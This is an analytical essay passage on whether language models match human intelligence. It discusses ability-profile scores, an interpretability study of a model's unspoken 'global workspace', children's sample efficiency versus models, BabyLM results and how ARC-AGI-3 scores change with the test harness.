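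Quattrociocchi and colleagues have better evidence that process matters. In an experiment they describe, people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still answered confidently. An editor would care about this difference even if the two agreed on every easy case. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in most jobs, but they rely partly on studies from 2023, when models were much weaker.

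Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the whole claim depends on functionalism, roughly the view that what a system does, rather than what it is made of, determines whether it has a mind. That would be a serious problem for someone claiming that models think as we do, but someone who claims only that they perform as well as we do need not take a position on functionalism.

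Others deny that any score could settle the matter. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which defends the argument of Landgrebe and Smith's book, says that recent audits of testing methods seriously undermine the evidence from benchmarks. Bad tests are a good reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but no reason to think it impossible.

*Turing cycles* (2026) argues that human-level intelligence is a set of intertwined abilities, so the answer to Chen and colleagues' question is yes in one sense and no in another. This may be the most sensible reply. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's similar idea of "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. A single scale from narrow to human-level to superhuman has no obvious place for a system that can solve research problems in mathematics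 but cannot think of a useful test.

### Scoring machines on a theory of human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues measure the tangle one ability at a time. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century from people's scores on mental tests. When people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, psychologists look for a common ability behind the two. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the resulting map of abilities into ten areas worth 10% each, and gave these scores in October 2025:

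| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

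A psychological theory is used here after all, but to test the machine rather than to build it. The theory describes which abilities go together in people, but explains much less about how any of them works.

Machines may not have the same pattern of abilities as people. A person who can solve hard equations can nearly always remember what happened last week, so an examiner can safely infer the second ability from the first, but that inference would be wrong for GPT-5. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using psychologists' work on the subject, even though psychologists have a definition of it.

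In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) criticises the equal weights. A system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for long-term memory gets 9 points towards AGI, though he doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would give GPT-5 zero. That would be too harsh, since people with severe amnesia can still reason well, but it shows how much the 57% depends on how the scores are combined, which the theory does not specify.

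Percentages also encourage the first-step fallacy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Such a figure suggests that the last 20% or 30% will be much like the rest, but GPT-5's total rose 30 points above GPT-4's without any improvement in storing memories.

### What do Marcus and Brooks say now?

Marcus does not think AGI is impossible, but in January 2026 he told the Korean newspaper 아시아경제 (Asia Business Daily, 2026) that deep learning alone will probably not produce it. He thinks AGI will require systems that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, along with ideas that nobody has had yet. He regards language models as pattern recognisers that go wrong in situations too unlike their training data.

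By November, Marcus was writing more about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he says training is ruinously expensive, profits remain elusive, and models are still unreliable. He allows that the models may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions people are investing. Even if he is right about the investment, the technology could still work, since many railway companies lost a lot of money on a technology that worked.

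Brooks's prediction about robots' dexterity is harder to test with the results above, because neither FrontierMath nor METR's software tasks measures what a machine can do with its hands.

### Reading a model's unspoken words

Interpretability researchers examine trained language models to try to find out why they work so well. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this can supplement tests of behaviour with evidence about what a model represents internally and how it uses those representations.

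In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of which concepts a model is using before it writes anything about them. At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, which every layer uses and changes. After the last layer, a simple calculation turns the list into scores for the next token. The list is much harder to interpret in the middle layers.

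Their method, the Jacobian lens, works out how a tiny change to the list in a middle layer would affect the list in the final layer, at that token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 passages:

*J* = average of (change in the final list / change in the middle list)

They multiply a middle list by *J*, apply the model's usual last step, and get a ranking of words. The average matters because a change might lead to a particular word in one passage by chance. A word that ranks highly after averaging is one the model is ready to use in many contexts.

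When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five. Meanwhile, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the request or the answer. In other tests, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified what a protein does from its sequence alone.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these unspoken words with the contents of a global workspace. In global workspace theory, the brain's many specialised processes work separately and unconsciously, and we become aware of information when it enters a space they share. We can then report it, hold it in mind and reason with it. The researchers found that the model could do similar things with the words in the lens. When they suppressed the representations of these words, the model could still write fluently and make simple inferences, but it struggled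 with more complex reasoning.

The resemblance is partial. In the theory, information in the brain circulates in loops, whereas a transformer passes it through the layers once for each token and has no obviously separate, competing processors. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The researchers take no position on whether the model has any experiences.

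Global workspace theory came from neuroscience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that much of the work was inspired by the version Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say they discussed the study with a member of the team while it was under way, and that it changed partly in response to their questions. Gurnee and colleagues could record everything inside their machine, as Jonas and Kording could with the microprocessor, but Gurnee's team also had a theory to guide what they looked for.

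The finding also counts against Vannacci. People already knew that the model predicts tokens, but they could not have deduced from this that it would have anything like a workspace. The researchers say it was not obvious that it should have one.

Researchers have also used what they learned to change a model. They trained it to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. When they removed the new representations, most of the improvement disappeared.

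### Does it count if the understanding comes afterwards?

Engineers built language models without a theory of the mind and have now started studying how the models work. Dietrich and colleagues had ruled out building first and understanding later. Whether this refutes the claim that such a theory is necessary depends on what the engineers built, and on whether the aim was to match the mind's abilities or to copy how it works.

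If the aim is to match people's performance, the claim is false for everything language models already do as well as people, because engineers built them without knowing how people write essays or solve equations, and they still don't know. If Chen and colleagues are right that the models have reached human level, the claim is false altogether. If their critics are right, the missing abilities, such as choosing a good research question or remembering what happened last week, may still need a theory. But anyone who expects this needs a reason, because people once said the same about conversation.

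So far, engineers have needed knowledge of the machine. They found by experiment which networks learn and which data help, and the work on ethical reflection suggests that interpretability may become part of how they build the next model. This knowledge is much closer to the theory of the machine that Rahimi wanted than to a theory of how people think.

If the aim is to copy the mind, language models hardly test the claim, because their builders were not trying to do that. Van Rooij's charge that such systems are "decoys" would be fair against anyone who presented them as copies. Language models may still resemble us in some ways that nobody intended. A network that learns to predict what people write could well benefit from some of the organisation that helps people think, and the workspace may be an example. So it may be possible to make even a partial copy of the mind without understanding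 it.

Understanding the mind does seem necessary for recognising one. Gurnee and colleagues could compare their model with a person only because neuroscientists had already proposed a theory of how conscious thought is organised, and that theory is still disputed. To check that a machine works as a whole person does, researchers would need a theory of the whole mind.

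## Do people learn in a way that machines still cannot match?

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that engineers use to train a language model. This is the most specific form of the complexity objection, because it concerns a particular ability that people have and machines may lack. Researchers call that ability sample efficiency, meaning how little experience or data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People also keep learning all their lives, which helps them cope with new situations.

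### A hundred million words and twenty hours

A 13-year-old has heard at most about 100 million words. Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, trained on 1.4 trillion, which is well over 10,000 for each of those words, according to the research competition BabyLM. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay on LessWrong, gives a figure of 40 trillion tokens for Meta's later Llama 4 Scout. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 30 trillion words, or 300,000 for every word the child has heard.

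The essay argues that most of the gap disappears in a fair comparison. It also understates the gap in words, putting it at four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000) when its own figures give more than five.

Driving shows a similar contrast. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun asked how a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles per hour. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a driver by June 2026, and the company also trains its software on billions of simulated miles. LeCun's answer was that people have a world model, which lets them predict what an action will do before they try it. For example, they can predict that a car will fall if it drives off a cliff.

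The comparison makes the teenager seem to learn faster than they do, because they have already spent about 100,000 waking hours learning to see, judge speeds and guess what other people will do. New drivers also crash more often than experienced ones, so 20 hours of practice is not enough to reach the standard that engineers set for self-driving cars.

Steven Byrnes replied to the essay with a fairer test, in which a general learning program gets the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He says no existing program could then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have built a self-driving car this much easier way. The essayist thinks there is a 60% chance that a far larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive from about two years of real driving. That program would start without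 a teenager's childhood experience, but two years of driving, if nonstop, is 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times LeCun's figure of 20.

### What machines lacked in 2017

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) tried to describe what people bring to a new task. They thought children have an intuitive physics from very early on, in which objects persist and don't pass through one another, and an intuitive psychology, in which people have goals. People use both to build causal models, which explain why things happen. They also make new concepts out of old parts, and what they have already learned helps them learn faster.

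"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" uses Frostbite as one of its main examples. In this Atari game, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. A DeepMind program that had practised for about 924 hours scored less than a tenth as much as a professional games tester who had practised for two. The tester could also have played for the lowest possible score, or tried to beat a friend by as little as possible, without learning the game again, whereas the program would have needed retraining.

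Some of these gaps have narrowed a great deal. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reported a program that beat human scores overall on a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. EfficientZero V2, from 2024, scored 29% above the human score on its median game. It learns to predict the results of its moves and plans with those predictions, which is roughly what LeCun means by a world model. But people still beat it on 11 of the 26 games, and on nine of those, including Frostbite, they beat every deep-learning program in the comparison.

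In a 2021 study, researchers wrote general assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a program by hand, and it then learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. This is good evidence that Lake and colleagues were right about what earlier programs lacked. Sutton could still say that engineers should let a machine learn such things for itself, and language models have learned some of them. A user can now tell a chatbot to play for the lowest score, and chatbots can often use a new notation after seeing one example.

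### Training on a child's share of words

Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round that also limited models to about ten passes through their text, because dozens of repetitions would be implausible for a child.

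Models can learn grammar from this much text. One test, BLiMP, gives a model pairs of sentences such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks", and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. Wilcox et al. (2025) draw a similar conclusion from the first round, though they add that the models did not learn by methods plausible for people.

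The models did much worse at other things, falling short of human scores on a general test of language understanding. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant. In the 100-million-word track, no new entry beat the previous year's winner overall.

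World knowledge has also been hard to learn from so little text. The test again offers two answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The best score on the 100-million-word leaderboard in September 2026 was 59.54%, according to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026). This low score partly reflects what the models were given to learn from, since a child who had only read about cups and never picked one up would also do badly.

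More worryingly, Charpentier and colleagues hoped to test the models by giving them examples in the prompt, but found that the models had seen too little text to learn from them reliably. Earlier research suggests that the mechanism networks use for this kind of learning appears only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child can learn the name of a new animal from a single example long before she has heard that many words.

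### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests how quickly a person or machine can learn an unfamiliar game. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and agents. The foundation has published 25 of the games and withheld 110, according to *Schema* (2026).

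Players score well by using few actions, and thinking does not count as an action. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median among the people who finished it. A system that finishes the level in a larger number of actions, *a*, gets:

score for the level = (*h* / *a*)²

If people need 20 actions, a system that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. *VISTA* (2026) explains that a system can score up to 115% on a level by using fewer actions than people. An unfinished level scores zero. The human baseline leaves out people who gave up, so it is somewhat better than a typical person's performance.

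In March, all the leading AI systems scored below 1%. But the low scores may have come as much from trouble seeing the games as from trouble learning them. *DiG-bench* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers recreated the logic of five of the games, as closely as they could, in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of these text versions, and people no longer needed fewer steps.

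OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard version of the test, but OpenAI found another problem with the test in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to what the software let it remember. No leading model had got past the first level of one game under the standard conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI changed the settings.

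### Why did one model get two scores?

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
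| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Standard harness lets the model carry only the notes it writes from one turn to the next. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, and condenses older parts of a long conversation to make room for new ones. Astra did much better with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

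The Standard harness treats all models alike, so it is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the volunteers also kept their memories between moves. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games.

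Astra is still expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $340 a game, assuming Astra played each of the 55 games in this part of the test once. ARC Prize paid its volunteers about $13 a game, plus bonuses. The organization calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

### Sutskever's two students

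Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks high scores can hide a basic weakness. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix one in a program, then brings back the first when told about the second.

Sutskever compared today's models to an extreme version of a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because what she has learned is more likely to help with other work. Sutskever also suspects that companies choose training tasks with the published tests in mind, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

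Astra's results are evidence against him, since the games it played were new to it. But ARC Prize thinks companies had trained models, perhaps unintentionally, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. When Gemini 3 worked on one of these puzzles, it used the correct numbers for the colours although nobody had told it the code. ARC Prize tried to make the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI trained Astra on, so they can't tell how much of its skill came from similar games.

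### Did evolution do the learning in advance?

People may learn quickly because evolution has already built much of what they need to know into their brains. If so, comparing a baby with an untrained network leaves out most of the baby's preparation.

People rely heavily on what they already know. The essay describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who removed familiar cues from a simple video game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks and disguising the ladders. When they hid the main cues together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. Most of the changes hardly affected a program that learned by trial and error, because it started without any knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

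This shows that people bring knowledge to a game, but most learned about ladders as children. Evolution can't have passed on much detailed knowledge, since Kurzweil's figure of 25 million bytes for the brain's design is tiny compared with the roughly 80 trillion the essay gives for a modern training set. Evolution might instead have given people a good method of learning, along with drives such as curiosity that direct their attention to useful things. Engineers would then still have to find that method.

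Sutskever accepts that evolution may give people an advantage in some things. He mentions a man who lost his emotions after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. Perhaps evolved emotions let people judge how well they are doing long before they see the result. But people are also efficient at learning to program, which evolution can't have prepared them for. Calcalistech quotes him as concluding that people have "better machine learning, period". Programming draws on older abilities such as language and planning, so the example isn't decisive, but it makes evolved knowledge a less complete explanation.

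### Does the gap dissolve?

The essay's other explanations include the child's senses and the size of the brain. In 2024 LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received over 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. The essay corrects several of his assumptions, particularly about how much each nerve fibre carries. For a 12-year-old, it gets:

10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 for the second eye × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

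That is about 15 times the information in a modern training set. But Byrnes points out that people who are blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else. He thinks that over 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, though he says he hasn't checked. If he is right, a blind child gets less information than the model does and still learns far more from it.

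The argument from size starts from the fact that larger networks need less data. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, while rumours put one of the largest models, Claude Mythos, at about 10 trillion adjustable numbers. The essay cites a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 and another team later corrected. With rounded numbers, it is:

loss = 1.82 + 482 / *N*^0.348 + 2085 / *D*^0.366

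*N* is the size of the network, *D* is the number of tokens it trains on, and a lower loss means better predictions. For a network the size of a brain trained on 100 million tokens, the term for size is only 0.006, but the term for data is about 2.46. The total loss is about 4.29, so the network typically gives the right token a probability of 1.4%. A network with 10 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens would have a loss of 1.86, which raises that probability to about 16%. Making the first network infinitely large would lower its loss by only 0.006. Nobody has tested the formula anywhere near these extremes, but if it holds, size can't explain how children learn language from so few words.

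Better methods also explain only part of the difference. The essay reports that using the same text four times is almost as good as having four times as much text, that training first on artificial patterns speeds up learning by up to 1.6 times, and that generating new documents related to the old ones gives up to 60% of the benefit of 20 times as much text. Even if these gains multiplied together and the last were worth the full factor of 20, they would reduce the amount of text needed by a factor of 128. That would still leave a factor of more than 2,000 from the earlier figure of 300,000.

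The essay therefore doesn't explain away the gap for a network trained from scratch, but it is much more convincing about learning after training. A trained model can use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once, and Astra learned new games with fewer actions than most people need. Employers care more about this kind of learning than about how much a worker had to read as a child.

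### Learning that lasts

People also keep what they learn, whereas a language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed once training ends. Astra can learn a game while it plays, but if somebody starts a new conversation the next day without its notes, it has to learn the game again. Engineers could train it further on what happened, but networks tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones, because the same numbers store both. Mixing in old material helps, but it takes a lot of work, while a person would remember the game without trying.

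Sutskever thinks this kind of continual learning is what makes people capable of so many jobs. He says that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead, and that even a superintelligent 15-year-old would know very little at first (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*).

Notes can replace some of this kind of learning. A model that keeps a file on a client can look up what the client said in March. But notes work better for facts than for skills. An editor who has read a thousand manuscripts can often tell by the second page that a novel won't work, but probably couldn't write down how.

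### Necessary, and far off?

Kokotajlo's tests for a missing ability are whether a machine needs it and whether engineers are unlikely to find it soon. A machine doesn't need to learn language from as few words as a child does. Engineers can train a model once and run millions of copies, so according to the essay, models could stay 100 times less efficient than people and still take over a great many jobs. Efficiency matters more where there is little to learn from, as with a rare disease or a company that reorganised last week. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill as efficiently as a person, which makes sample efficiency necessary by definition. Sample efficiency isn't necessary by definition under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI only in terms of economically valuable work.

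Continual learning seems more likely to be necessary, because people can hardly do a job for a year without it. Long conversations and good notes might be enough for many jobs, but nobody has shown that they are enough for all.

The second test is harder to apply. Learning unfamiliar games looked like a clear human advantage in March 2026, but by September that advantage had largely gone, at least on the games tested. The speed of that change is some reason to doubt that continual learning will take decades. But four years of BabyLM have not produced a model that learns about the world from as few words as a child encounters, and no general learning program has passed Byrnes's driving test.

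One reader of the essay thinks the ingredients for efficient learning already exist, but sees no clear way to use them in the leading models. The reader says a working prototype could appear at any time and reach those models within a year, as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did in 2025. Sutskever also expects the answer to come from new research, and doubts that making models 100 times bigger would transform them. If he is right, growth in computing power is a poor guide to when machines will learn as people do.
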